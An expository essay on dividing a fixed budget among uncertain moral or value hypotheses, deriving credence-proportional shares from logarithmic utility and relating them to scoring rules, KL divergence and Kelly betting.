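# Dividing a Budget Among Uncertain Values: Logarithmic Utility, Kelly Betting and Shares Proportional to Credence

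## Uncertain values and a budget to divide

Dividing a budget among uncertain values is a problem in decision theory and moral philosophy. An agent has a fixed budget, such as money, time or computing power, and several candidate accounts of what is worth pursuing, which favour different uses of that budget. The agent does not know which account is right and cannot wait to find out, so it has to decide how much to devote to each.

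Philanthropists face this problem in practice. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a donor, Jane, who is torn between a moral theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours soup kitchens near home. They find it intuitive that Jane should divide her fortune in proportion to her confidence in each theory. They cite the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which spreads its backers' money over several "worldviews", apparently on the same principle. The problem also arises for machines. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, model a firefighting robot that can save either an unconscious patient or a hospital's store of insulin, and whose choice depends on the weight it gives to rival ethical theories. Unlike the robot, an agent with a budget can give something to each side.

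### Value hypotheses and credences

A *value hypothesis* is one candidate account of what is worth pursuing, with its own way of scoring outcomes. An agent's *credence* in hypothesis $i$, written $p_i$, is the probability it assigns to that hypothesis being right. Szabo and Modgil use the usual formal definition, in which each theory gets a number between 0 and 1 and the numbers sum to 1. They mostly interpret these numbers as the proportions of a population that endorse each theory, but the same mathematics applies to one agent's degrees of belief.

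An agent has 100 units to spend and three hypotheses about what matters: relieving human poverty, reducing animal suffering, and preserving great works of art. Its credences in them are 60%, 30% and 10%, respectively, and exactly one is right. The aims are also separate, so spending on one neither helps nor harms the others. Real causes are seldom this simple, but the simple case shows most clearly what determines how to divide the budget. A hypothesis's *share* is the fraction of the 100 units that goes to its aim.

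### How value grows with spending

The shares depend on both the credences and how much good each further unit does. The *utility function* $u_i(x)$ is how good it is, according to hypothesis $i$, for $x$ units to go to its aim. *Marginal utility* is the extra utility from one more unit.

If utility is *linear*, as with $u(x) = x$, marginal utility is constant, so the hundredth unit adds 1, just as the first did. If utility is *concave*, marginal utility falls as spending rises. With $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$, for example, the first 25 units raise utility from 0 to 5, but raising it from 5 to 10 takes another 75. Concavity also makes the midpoint between two amounts worth more than an even gamble between them. Under square-root utility, 50 units for certain have a utility of about 7.1, while a coin flip between nothing and 100 units averages only 5.

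The *logarithm* is the concave function that matters most for this problem, and its use as a measure of value goes back to 1738. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli wanted to explain why a very poor man with a lottery ticket, equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing, would be wise to sell it for 9,000, while a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (English translation 1954), proposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what one already has. In symbols, a small gain $dx$ on top of a fortune $x$ adds utility

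$$du = b\,\frac{dx}{x},$$

where $b$ is a constant. Adding up these small gains from a starting fortune $a$ gives $u = b \log(x/a)$.

Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility, because $\log(2x) = \log x + \log 2$. Going from 1 unit to 2 adds about 0.69 (in natural logarithms, with $b = 1$), and so does going from 50 to 100, although the first step takes one unit and the second takes fifty. Going from 50 to 51 adds only about 0.02. As $x$ approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit. Bernoulli avoided this problem by counting a person's earning capacity as wealth, even a beggar's, so that everyone who is not starving has some wealth.

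Bernoulli's curve describes what money is worth to its owner. Applying it to a value hypothesis is a further assumption. Bernoulli himself noted an exception to the curve, a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats but needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom, and who therefore values the next gain more than a poorer man would. The assumption can fail in the same way for a cause if a project achieves nothing until it is fully funded.

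### Averaging over the hypotheses

The standard way to choose under uncertainty is to maximize *expected utility*, the average of an option's possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a physician, Jill, who has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Suppose a cure has utility 100, relief 90 and death −100. Then B and C each have an expected utility of 0 and A has 90, so Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows that either B or C would do better.

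MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, carry the method over to uncertainty about morality itself. The *choiceworthiness* of an option, according to a moral theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Its *expected choiceworthiness* is the average of its choiceworthiness across the theories, each weighted by the agent's credence in it, and the proposal is to pick the option for which this average is highest. In the budget problem an option is a division of the 100 units into amounts $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and the quantity to maximize is

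$$V = 0.6\,u_1(x_1) + 0.3\,u_2(x_2) + 0.1\,u_3(x_3).$$

Suppose first that all three utilities are linear and share a scale, so each unit counts for 1 if it goes to the aim that really matters and 0 otherwise. The possible divisions then score as follows.

| Division (poverty / animals / art) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 60 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 36 + 9 + 1 = 46 |
| equal thirds | 33.3 |
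| 0 / 100 / 0 | 30 |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 10 |

The best choice is a *concentrated allocation*, which puts the whole budget on one hypothesis's aim. Moving one unit from animals to poverty loses 0.3 and gains 0.6, and because marginal utility is constant, the same is true of every further unit until none of the budget is left for animals.

The lead need not be large. With two hypotheses at 51% and 49%, spending everything on the likelier aim has an expected score of 51, an even split scores 50, and spending everything on the other aim scores 49. So the whole budget goes to the likelier aim, and a shift of two percentage points in credence moves all of it to the other. When the credences are that close, though, the choice makes very little difference to the expected score, and at exactly 50% each, every division scores the same.

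Giving everything to one aim can maximize expected choiceworthiness even when both aims have some value under each theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming is five times as choiceworthy as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the ratio is reversed. If she gives $d$ per cent of her money to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, expected choiceworthiness is $260 + 0.8d$, which is 308 for a 60/40 split and 340 if deworming gets everything.

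Averaging over the hypotheses differs from following the likeliest one, a rule philosophers call "my favourite theory", and the two can recommend different options when the stakes differ. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the case of an agent with 51% credence that option A is slightly better than B, and 49% credence that A is enormously worse. The favourite-theory rule picks A, while averaging picks B. In the running example, if a unit for animals counted for three on the animal hypothesis instead of one, it would be worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 in expectation against 0.6 for a unit spent on poverty, and the whole 100 units would move to animals. With linear utilities, then, credence and stakes together determine which single option receives the whole budget.

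This relies heavily on the common scale, and philosophers have long disputed whether such a scale exists. Some moral theories cover only permissions and prohibitions, others only better and worse outcomes, and Kaczmarek and colleagues doubt that one scale can measure both. MacAskill and colleagues think that comparisons across theories are often meaningful, and that there are principled ways to put theories on one scale even when they are not.

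### What concavity changes

Jill's drug A beat the gamble because it was nearly as good as a cure, with a utility of 90 when the midpoint between cure and death was 0. Splitting a budget offers no such option under linear utilities, because half the money produces exactly half the value, but it does under concave utilities, where half the money produces more than half the value.

Suppose the utilities in the running example are logarithmic, and the agent has put 98 units into poverty and one each into animals and art. Taking a unit from poverty lowers $V$ by 0.6 × log(98/97), or about 0.006. Giving that unit to animals doubles their share and raises $V$ by 0.3 × log 2, or about 0.21, roughly 34 times the loss. Giving it to art instead would raise $V$ by about 0.07, even though art has only 10% credence. The agent should keep moving units out of poverty until no further move raises $V$, which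 leaves the budget much less concentrated than it was at the start.

Stuart Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) describes a version of this problem in which a robot collects reward by standing in one of two squares but does not know which square's reward is the real one. If reward is linear in time, the robot goes to the square that is more likely to be the real one and stays there forever. If returns diminish even mildly, it keeps going back to both.

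It is an open question how much of this applies to real values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) distinguishes linear moral views, on which value grows in proportion to resources, from views that a modest amount can almost fully satisfy. It predicts that two linear views would gain little from compromising with each other. The size of the budget relative to existing resources also matters. Bernoulli pointed out that his utility curve is close to a straight line when the possible gains are tiny compared with existing wealth. Similarly, a small donor to a cause that already receives millions faces nearly linear returns, so the argument for concentrating the budget applies again.

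Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss James, who has a fixed philanthropic budget and is unsure how to weigh poverty relief against animal welfare. They report anecdotally that people in his position feel strongly drawn to splitting the money, but note that averaging can justify a split only if returns to at least one cause diminish. They tentatively accept this result and hold that, without diminishing returns, splitting is no better than concentrating, even if intuition suggests otherwise. Kaczmarek and colleagues, however, are more confident that Jane should split than that she should maximize an average, so they count the recommendation to concentrate against the averaging rule.

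### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about values

Part of that disagreement is over whether doubt about values works like doubt about facts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example of factual doubt is a walker deciding whether to pack waterproofs without knowing if it will rain. Doubt about values can remain even when someone knows all the facts. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what each choice would do, but not whether she is obliged to give the money away, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are.

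They argue that the same decision rule should cover both kinds of doubt. One objection is that moral truths, if there are any, are necessary truths, so it makes no sense to speak of the chance that a moral theory is right. They reply that the digits of π are necessary too, yet someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit can sensibly pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is a 7. They also describe Sophie, who is unsure whether chickens are persons and cannot tell whether her doubt concerns what chickens experience or what personhood requires. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she would have to settle that before deciding whether to eat chicken, which would be odd.

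Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that people want a good compromise between theories under moral uncertainty, whereas they want a good gamble under factual uncertainty. Some philosophers reject the whole inquiry. They hold that what an agent ought to do depends on the true moral principles and not on its credences about them, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls externalism. An agent that does not know the true principles then has no guidance it can use.

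The walker knows by evening whether it rained, and anyone with a computer can check the digit of π, but there may never be an event that reveals whether poverty, animal suffering or art was what mattered. The agent may change its mind after reflection or argument, but money it spent on the right hypothesis does not come back with winnings, as a gambler's winning stake does. This is a reason for caution about Kelly betting, a rule for sizing repeated wagers that leads to the same formula as logarithmic utility does here.

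The agent with 100 units needs to know when to split them and by what rule. Diminishing returns give it a reason to split them but don't determine the shares. Kaczmarek and colleagues observe that averaging yields shares equal to the credences only in special cases, such as when returns diminish at exactly the right rate. For separate aims like these, logarithmic returns diminish at that rate.

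## Computing the shares under logarithmic utility

With logarithmic utility for every aim, the agent has to choose amounts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that maximize

$$V = \sum_i p_i \ln x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i = B,$$

where $B$ is the budget and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. At the best division, moving money from one aim to another no longer raises $V$, so the last unit must be worth the same everywhere.

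The derivative of $\ln x$ is $1/x$, so the last unit spent on aim $i$ adds about $p_i/x_i$ to $V$. If $\lambda$ is the common value of the last unit, then

$$\frac{p_i}{x_i} = \lambda \quad \text{for every } i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_i = \frac{p_i}{\lambda}.$$

The amounts sum to $B$ and the credences sum to 1, which makes $\lambda = 1/B$ and

$$x_i = p_i B.$$

This is the *proportional rule*, which gives each hypothesis a share equal to its credence. In the running example the amounts are 60, 30 and 10, and the last unit spent on each aim is worth 0.6/60 = 0.3/30 = 0.1/10 = 0.01. Poverty gets six times as much money as art, so one more unit for poverty does a sixth as much good, if poverty is what matters, as one more unit for art does if art is what matters. But the agent is also six times as confident that poverty is what matters, so the two factors cancel.

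Because the logarithm is concave, $V$ has a single peak, so the point where the marginal values are equal is the maximum. Every aim gets some of the budget, since $V$ falls without limit as any $x_i$ approaches zero. The shares don't depend on the size of the budget, so with 1,000 units the agent would spend 600, 300 and 100.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, used the same fact to work out how a gambler should bet. For a fixed total $\sum Y_i$, Kelly notes that $\sum X_i \log Y_i$ is largest when each $Y_i$ is proportional to $X_i$. This version is slightly more general because the multipliers $X_i$ don't have to be probabilities, so it still applies if the agent multiplies its credences by another factor.

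### Efficiency and weight

Suppose the agent finds an animal charity that achieves five times as much per unit as it had assumed. The utility of spending $x$ on animals becomes $\ln(5x) = \ln 5 + \ln x$. The $\ln 5$ term is the same however the agent divides the money, so the best amounts are still 60, 30 and 10.

The share for animals stays the same, even though a better opportunity usually attracts more money, because two effects cancel. Each unit buys five times as much good, but the units already spent on animals have also bought five times as much, so under logarithmic utility a further bit of good is worth a fifth of what it was. Kelly noticed the same thing about horse races, where the gambler who wants the fastest long-run growth "ignores the posted odds". *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister, 2019) compares this gambler with one who maximizes expected winnings,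 which is the linear case, and so puts everything on the horse with the highest product of probability and odds.

A multiplier outside the logarithm behaves differently. If hypothesis $i$ has utility $w_i \ln x_i$, the last unit is worth $w_i p_i / x_i$, and the best amounts are

$$x_i = \frac{w_i p_i}{\sum_j w_j p_j}\, B.$$

With weights of 1, 2 and 1 for poverty, animals and art, the products $w_i p_i$ are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. They sum to 1.3, so the agent spends about 46%, 46% and 8% of the budget on them, respectively.

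The weight $w_i$ measures how much doubling the resources for hypothesis $i$'s aim matters if that hypothesis is right. So the proportional rule assumes that a doubling matters equally under every hypothesis. This comparison across moral theories is open to the same doubts as the common scale in the linear case.

It also makes a statement like "animals matter three times as much" ambiguous. If it means each unit spent on animals produces three times as much good, and the logarithm applies to the good produced, the amounts don't change. If it means each doubling of spending on animals is worth three times a doubling elsewhere, the amounts become 37.5, 56.25 and 6.25. Logarithmic utility therefore prevents enormous claims about efficiency from dominating the budget, but it doesn't prevent enormous weights from doing so. A hypothesis with 1% credence and a weight of 1,000 would receive 91% of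 the budget if its rivals had a weight of 1.

For some aims, the weights can come from data. *When causes multiply* considers causes whose contributions multiply together, such as economic and cultural progress. If the outcome is $x^{\gamma} y^{\delta}$, its logarithm is $\gamma \ln x + \delta \ln y$, so the exponents act as weights. Each exponent is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which the outcome rises when that input rises by 1%. If $\gamma$ is ten times $\delta$, then $x$ should get ten times as much money. But elasticities usually change as the inputs change, so a measured ratio may only show which cause needs money most at the moment. Measuring elasticities also requires an agreed outcome, which rival moral theories may not have.

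### When others already spend on an aim

So far the agent has been the only funder. If others already spend $m_i$ on aim $i$ and each aim's utility depends on its total funding, the agent should maximize $\sum_i p_i \ln(m_i + x_i)$. The last unit spent on aim $i$ is worth $p_i/(m_i + x_i)$, so the totals $m_i + x_i$ should be proportional to the credences.

Suppose others spend 50 units on poverty and nothing on animals or art. The agent's 100 units bring the total to 150, and the best division is 90 for poverty, 45 for animals and 15 for art. The agent therefore spends 40, 45 and 15, giving more to animals than to poverty even though animals have half of poverty's credence.

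The usual argument for logarithmic returns supports counting everyone's money in the field. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt imagines a field with many separate problems, whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude and are uncorrelated with their benefits. If people solve the easiest problems first, and each order of magnitude contains roughly the same number of problems, then every doubling of the field's total resources produces roughly the same benefit. The approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. It is also slightly too pessimistic in a toy model with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, where people work on all of them at once. Going from 200 to 1,000 units of resources cuts the marginal return to about a quarter of its earlier value, while logarithmic returns would cut it to a fifth.

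Existing spending can also exceed an aim's best total. If others spend 400 on poverty, there are 500 units altogether and poverty's 60% would be 300, which is less than it already has. The agent can't take money back, so it gives poverty nothing and divides its 100 units between the other two aims in proportion to their credences, with 75 for animals and 25 for art. In this example, the agent gives poverty nothing once others spend at least 150 on it.

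Engineers call this calculation *water-filling*. In *Water Filling in Communications*, Gowers, Hill and colleagues divide one unit of transmitter power among three channels with starting levels of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, to maximize the sum of the logarithms of the final levels. The best additions are 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133, which bring all three channels up to 1.333, much as water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor settles at one height. With unequal credences, the agent instead levels $(m_i + x_i)/p_i$, the total spending per unit of credence. To do this by hand, the agent can compute $p_i(B + \sum_j m_j) - m_i$ for each aim and drop any aim with a negative result. The agent then rescales the remaining credences to sum to 1 and repeats the calculation for those aims, counting only their existing funds.

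A small donor's best choice can be a *concentrated allocation*, in which it gives everything to one aim. Suppose others spend 6,000, 3,000 and 900 units on the three aims, and the agent has 100 units to give. The best totals for the combined 10,000 units are 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000, so the agent should give all 100 to art, in which it has only 10% credence. This assumes that other people's spending is fixed, so a donor whose gifts lead others to withdraw theirs would need a different calculation.

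Efficiency matters again if an aim already has some *benefit* that doesn't depend on the agent's money. Suppose poverty relief already has 50 units of benefit from economic growth, and each unit the agent spends adds five more. Then its utility is $\ln(50 + 5x) = \ln 5 + \ln(10 + x)$, as if others had spent 10 units instead of 50, and the best amounts are 56, 33 and 11. If each unit spent added only one unit of benefit, the best amounts would again be 40, 45 and 15. Kelly found the same pattern at racetracks that keep a cut of the bets. The gambler does best to hold back some cash, which keeps its value whichever horse wins. The best fraction to bet on a horse is its probability of winning minus the ratio of the cash fraction to the odds, or zero if that is negative, so the gambler can no longer ignore the odds.

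### What the wrong shares cost

An agent might use the wrong shares because it miscalculated, because a rule limits what it can give, or because it rounded. Suppose it is the only funder again, its credences are $p_i$, and it spends fractions $q_i$ of the budget. Then $V = \ln B + \sum_i p_i \ln q_i$. Subtracting this from the best possible value, $\ln B + \sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, gives the loss:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

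This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its unit is the *nat* when the logarithms are natural.

The KL divergence is never negative. For any positive number $t$, $\ln t \le t - 1$, so

$$-D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} \le \sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i} - 1\right) = \sum_i q_i - \sum_i p_i = 0,$$

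with equality only when $q_i = p_i$ for every $i$. This is a second proof of the proportional rule, with no derivatives, and it is the reason *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) gives for betting in proportion to the true probabilities. Bleuler and colleagues write a gambler's expected logarithmic return as three terms, and the only one that depends on the bets is $-D(p\,\|\,b)$, where $b$ is the set of bets. So the cost of a given mistake is the same whatever the odds, and likewise an aim's efficiency has no effect on the cost of the wrong shares.

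A loss in nats is hard to judge, but it converts into money. The *equivalent budget loss* is the fraction of the budget the agent could give up and still do as well by dividing the rest optimally. Losing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the budget lowers $V$ by $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, so

$$\varepsilon = 1 - e^{-D(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

For credences of 60%, 30% and 10%:

| Division (poverty / animals / art) | Loss in nats | Equivalent budget loss |
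|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 / 35 / 15 | 0.023 | 2.2% |
| 70 / 25 / 5 | 0.032 | 3.1% |
| 66 / 33 / 1 | 0.144 | 13% |
| equal thirds | 0.201 | 18% |
| 98 / 1 / 1 | 0.956 | 62% |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | infinite | 100% |

Moderate errors in the shares do little harm. For small errors the loss is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (q_i - p_i)^2/p_i$, so halving every error cuts the loss to about a quarter. Even an equal split, which ignores the credences, costs less than a fifth of the budget. The loss is much larger when an aim with substantial credence gets almost nothing. Because each squared error is divided by $p_i$, an error of five percentage points does much more harm on art, which has the lower credence, than on poverty. Someone who accepts logarithmic utility but isn't sure of the exact shares should therefore worry more about giving an aim far too little than about the second digit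 of its share.

These figures are calculated as if the agent's credences were correct. They measure how far its spending departs from its own beliefs, so an agent with badly mistaken credences can still have a loss of zero.

### Why only the logarithm works

For a particular set of credences, many utility functions besides the logarithm give proportional shares. With credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, a concave utility function $u$ gives shares of 60, 30 and 10 as long as its slopes satisfy $0.6\,u'(60) = 0.3\,u'(30) = 0.1\,u'(10)$, and it can have almost any shape between those points. But the proportional rule is meant to hold for all credences, which restricts $u$ much more.

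Measure spending as a fraction of the budget, so that $B = 1$. Suppose there are three hypotheses with the same differentiable utility function $u$, and the best shares equal the credences for every possible set of positive credences. The last unit must then be worth the same on any two aims with credences $s$ and $t$:

$$s\,u'(s) = t\,u'(t).$$

The third hypothesis can take up whatever credence is left, so this holds for any positive $s$ and $t$ that sum to less than 1. If two numbers sum to 1 or more, such as 0.7 and 0.6, each of them can be compared with a small third number, such as 0.1, and so they must agree with each other. It follows that $t\,u'(t)$ is the same constant $c$ for every $t$ between 0 and 1. Then $u'(t) = c/t$, and integrating gives

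$$u(t) = c \ln t + d.$$

The constant $c$ must be positive, because otherwise the proportional shares would not be optimal. The constant $d$ does not affect the choice. The same argument works with more than three hypotheses.

This argument fails when there are only two hypotheses. If one has credence $s$, the other must have $1-s$, so the condition links 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.7 to 0.3, but not 0.6 to 0.7. The quadratic function $u(t) = -(1-t)^2$ satisfies the condition because $t\,u'(t) = 2t(1-t)$ doesn't change when $t$ and $1-t$ are swapped. An agent with this utility function and credences of 60% and 40% divides 100 units 60/40, in proportion to its credences. But with credences of 60%, 30% and 10%, it spends about 67, 33 and 0 units.

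A proof in *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) gets this step wrong by inferring the logarithm directly from the two-outcome condition, which the quadratic function also meets. The proof's next step adds the requirement that $u(rt) = u(r) + u(t)$ plus a constant, which does exclude the quadratic.

If the rule has to hold at every budget size as well as at every set of credences, two hypotheses are enough to show that utility is logarithmic. Any two positive amounts $s$ and $t$ are the proportional division of a budget of $s + t$, so $s\,u'(s) = t\,u'(t)$ for all positive amounts, and the logarithm follows again. The quadratic function doesn't give proportional shares at every budget size. If the agent has only 50 units, half its original budget, but still measures utility against the original 100, then with credences of 60% and 40% it would spend 40 and 10 rather than the proportional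 30 and 20.

*In favor of logarithmic scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) proves the result for three or more hypotheses without assuming that $u$ is differentiable. It also gives a two-outcome counterexample built from pieces of the quadratic with jumps between them, so with two hypotheses and a fixed budget, the utility function doesn't even have to be continuous.

### Shares as forecasts

McCutcheon was writing about forecasts, which a *scoring rule* grades once the outcome is known, based on the probabilities the forecaster assigned to the possible outcomes. A rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real probabilities, and *local* if the score depends only on the probability they gave to the outcome that happened. *Heckerthoughts* (2023) gives the example of a company that rewards experts with a proper score to get their honest probabilities for events such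 as the passage of a law. The logarithmic rule, which gives a score of $\ln q_i$ when outcome $i$ happens, is both proper and local.

The budget problem has the same structure as scoring a probability forecast. The shares correspond to the stated probabilities, the correct hypothesis to the outcome, and the utility of the amount spent on its aim to the score. The score is proper when the best shares always equal the credences. It is local because the aims are separate, so only the spending on the right one counts. The loss formula also carries over, since *Proper local scoring rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) shows that the expected loss in score from misstating a forecast under the logarithmic rule is the KL divergence.

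Forecasting theory also covers the case where the hypotheses have different utility functions. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012) states that with more than two outcomes, a local rule is proper only if the score is a positive multiple of $\ln q_i$, the same for every outcome, plus a constant that may depend on the outcome. Budget shares can therefore still match credences when aims differ in efficiency, which only adds a constant, but not when they differ in weight.

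Locality excludes the best-known rival, the quadratic or *Brier* score, which adds up the squared errors on all the outcomes. The Brier score is proper for any number of outcomes, but it depends on how the forecaster divided probability among the outcomes that didn't happen. McCutcheon objects to this with the example of a coin toss that is followed by a die roll only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 70%, but they disagree about the die. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die, but Amy still gets a worse Brier score than Beatrice because of what she believed about the die.

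In the running example, if poverty is what matters, a Brier-style utility would rate a 60/20/20 split above 60/30/10, even though both give poverty 60 units and the other 40 do no good. There is no reason to prefer either split when the aims are separate. If they overlapped, the division of those 40 units could matter, and the proof would no longer apply.

Some critics think the logarithmic score is too harsh. The economist Reinhard Selten complained that it makes it unforgivable to give zero probability to something that then happens, since the penalty is infinite. McCutcheon replies that a forecaster who puts the probability at one in a trillion loses only about 40 bits, and that one who puts it at zero deserves the penalty because they were willing to bet against the event at any odds. This defence is reasonable for forecasts but weaker for budgets. The proportional rule gives a hypothesis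 with one-in-a-million credence 0.0001 units of the agent's 100, and an agent that doesn't send it may think that so little money would achieve nothing.

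## Checking whether the argument for Kelly betting applies

Kelly derived the proportional formula without assuming that money has diminishing returns. Kelly's gambler splits money across outcomes in proportion to their probabilities because this makes the money grow fastest over a long series of bets. If the same reasoning applied to value hypotheses, an agent could use the proportional rule even if it doubted that its aims have logarithmic returns.

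### The horse race

Kelly imagined a gambler who starts with $V_0$ dollars and bets on one race after another. Horse $i$ wins each race with probability $p_i$, whatever happened in earlier races, and a dollar on the winner returns $\alpha_i$ dollars, including the stake. The gambler puts a fraction $b_i$ of the current bankroll on horse $i$, and the fractions sum to 1. If horse $i$ wins, the bankroll becomes $b_i \alpha_i$ times what it was. After $N$ races, of which horse $i$ has won $W_i$, the gambler has

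$$V_N = V_0 \prod_i (b_i \alpha_i)^{W_i}.$$

By the law of large numbers, $W_i/N$ approaches $p_i$ as the races go on. The growth rate, $\frac{1}{N}\log_2 (V_N/V_0)$, therefore approaches

$$G = \sum_i p_i \log_2 b_i + \sum_i p_i \log_2 \alpha_i.$$

A growth rate of 1 means the bankroll doubles once per race in the long run. The bets appear only in the first sum, which is also what an agent with logarithmic utility maximizes. The best bets are therefore $b_i = p_i$, whatever the odds.

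Suppose three horses have the probabilities of the running example, 60%, 30% and 10%, and winning bets on them pay 2, 4 and 4 times the stake. A gambler with \$100 bets \$60, \$30 and \$10, and has \$120 after the race if either of the first two horses wins, or \$40 if the third does. If the gambler keeps dividing the money this way, it grows by about 7.5% a race in the long run. Putting everything on the favourite has a higher mean return, 20% a race against 12%, but it leaves the gambler with nothing the first time the favourite loses.

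The bankroll grows because the odds differ from the true probabilities. At odds of $1/p_i$, which Kelly calls fair, the same bets return \$100 whichever horse wins, so the bankroll never grows.

Kelly's main theorem concerns a gambler with a private wire that carries information about the result while bets are still open. After each message, the gambler bets in proportion to the updated probabilities. The maximum growth rate without the wire is $\sum_i p_i \log_2 \alpha_i - H(X)$, where $H(X) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ is the *entropy* of the result, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With the wire, the average uncertainty that remains after a message, $H(X|Y)$, replaces $H(X)$. The wire therefore raises growth by

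$$H(X) - H(X|Y),$$

which is the *mutual information* between the message and the result. The odds cancel out of this difference.

For example, suppose the odds are fair and the gambler learns from the wire only whether the favourite won. If it did, the gambler bets everything on it and multiplies the bankroll by 1.67. If it didn't, the other two horses now have probabilities of 75% and 25%, and betting in those proportions multiplies the bankroll by 2.5 whichever of them wins. The first case happens 60% of the time and the second 40%, so the growth rate is about 0.97 bits a race, which equals the entropy of a 60/40 question. Without the wire, the growth rate would be zero.

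### An even-money bet with a 60% chance

Kelly's first example was a wire that reports baseball games between evenly matched teams without error, so the gambler can safely bet everything and double the bankroll each time. Kelly then considered a wire that makes some errors. If its reports are right 60% of the time, the gambler has an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning. Staking a fraction $f$ of the bankroll multiplies it by $1+f$ after a win and $1-f$ after a loss, so the growth rate is

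$$G(f) = 0.6 \log_2(1+f) + 0.4 \log_2(1-f).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.6/(1+f) = 0.4/(1-f)$, so $f = 0.2$. The gambler should stake 20%, which yields about 2% growth per bet.

This is the proportional rule in another form. A gambler with \$100 who stakes \$20 on one team at even money ends up with \$120 or \$80. Betting \$60 on that team and \$40 on the other gives the same two results, because \$40 on each side cancels out.

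Here is how three stakes compare over ten bets, as multiples of the starting bankroll.

| Stake each time | Mean | Median | Chance of ending below the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 | 37% |
| 40% | 2.16 | 0.98 | 62% |
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | 99.4% |

The gambler who stakes everything has by far the highest mean, but all of it comes from the 0.6% of cases with ten wins in a row, which turn one dollar into 1,024 dollars. In all other cases the gambler goes broke. Staking 40% is also too much, because the bankroll shrinks towards zero in the long run at any stake above about 39%, even though every bet is favourable.

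Rules other than maximizing the growth rate can also take account of risk. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* works through the same bet and confirms the Kelly stake of 20%, but proposes maximizing mean growth divided by the standard deviation of growth instead. The best stake under that criterion is zero.

### From horses to portfolios

The same idea extends to investments. If a dollar in asset $i$ becomes $X_i$ dollars after one period, an investor with shares $b_i$ multiplies their wealth by $\sum_j b_j X_j$. The *growth-optimal portfolio* is the set of shares that maximizes the expected logarithm of this sum. Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, gives the condition that these shares satisfy for every asset in the portfolio:

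$$E\left[\frac{X_i}{\sum_j b_j X_j}\right] = 1, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad E\left[\frac{b_i X_i}{\sum_j b_j X_j}\right] = b_i.$$

The expression in the second bracket is the fraction of wealth in asset $i$ at the end of the period. With the best shares, its expected value equals the fraction the investor put in that asset at the start.

This explains why probabilities alone determine the bets in a horse race. Only the winner pays, so after the race all the gambler's wealth has come from one horse. The fraction from horse $i$ is 1 if it wins and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is $p_i$. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, Breiman states the general result that if the events bet on don't overlap, the best shares equal the probabilities at any odds.

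If several assets can pay at once, shares generally don't equal probabilities. Take a stock that doubles with probability 0.6 and otherwise halves, and an investor who can also hold cash. With a fraction $b$ in the stock, wealth grows by a factor of $1+b$ or $1-b/2$, so the best $b$ satisfies

$$\frac{0.6}{1+b} = \frac{0.4 \times 0.5}{1-b/2}.$$

The solution is $b = 0.8$, so the investor puts 80% in the stock and keeps 20% in cash. Cash keeps its value in both cases and the stock keeps half its value in the bad one, so the best share depends on the size of the gains and losses as well as their probability. If the stock were equally likely to double or halve, the best share would be 50%, which equals the probability only by coincidence. In this example, each extra percentage point of probability that the stock doubles raises its share by three points, until the share reaches 100% at a probability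 of two thirds.

Cash has the same effect at a racetrack that keeps a cut of the bets. Suppose the odds on the three horses are 2, 3 and 5. The second horse returns 90 cents per dollar on average, so a gambler who maximizes expected winnings would not bet on it. Kelly's gambler keeps 60% of the bankroll in cash and bets 30% on the favourite, 10% on the second horse and nothing on the third. The bet on the second horse loses money on average, but it works as insurance because it reduces the gambler's loss if that horse wins instead of the favourite.

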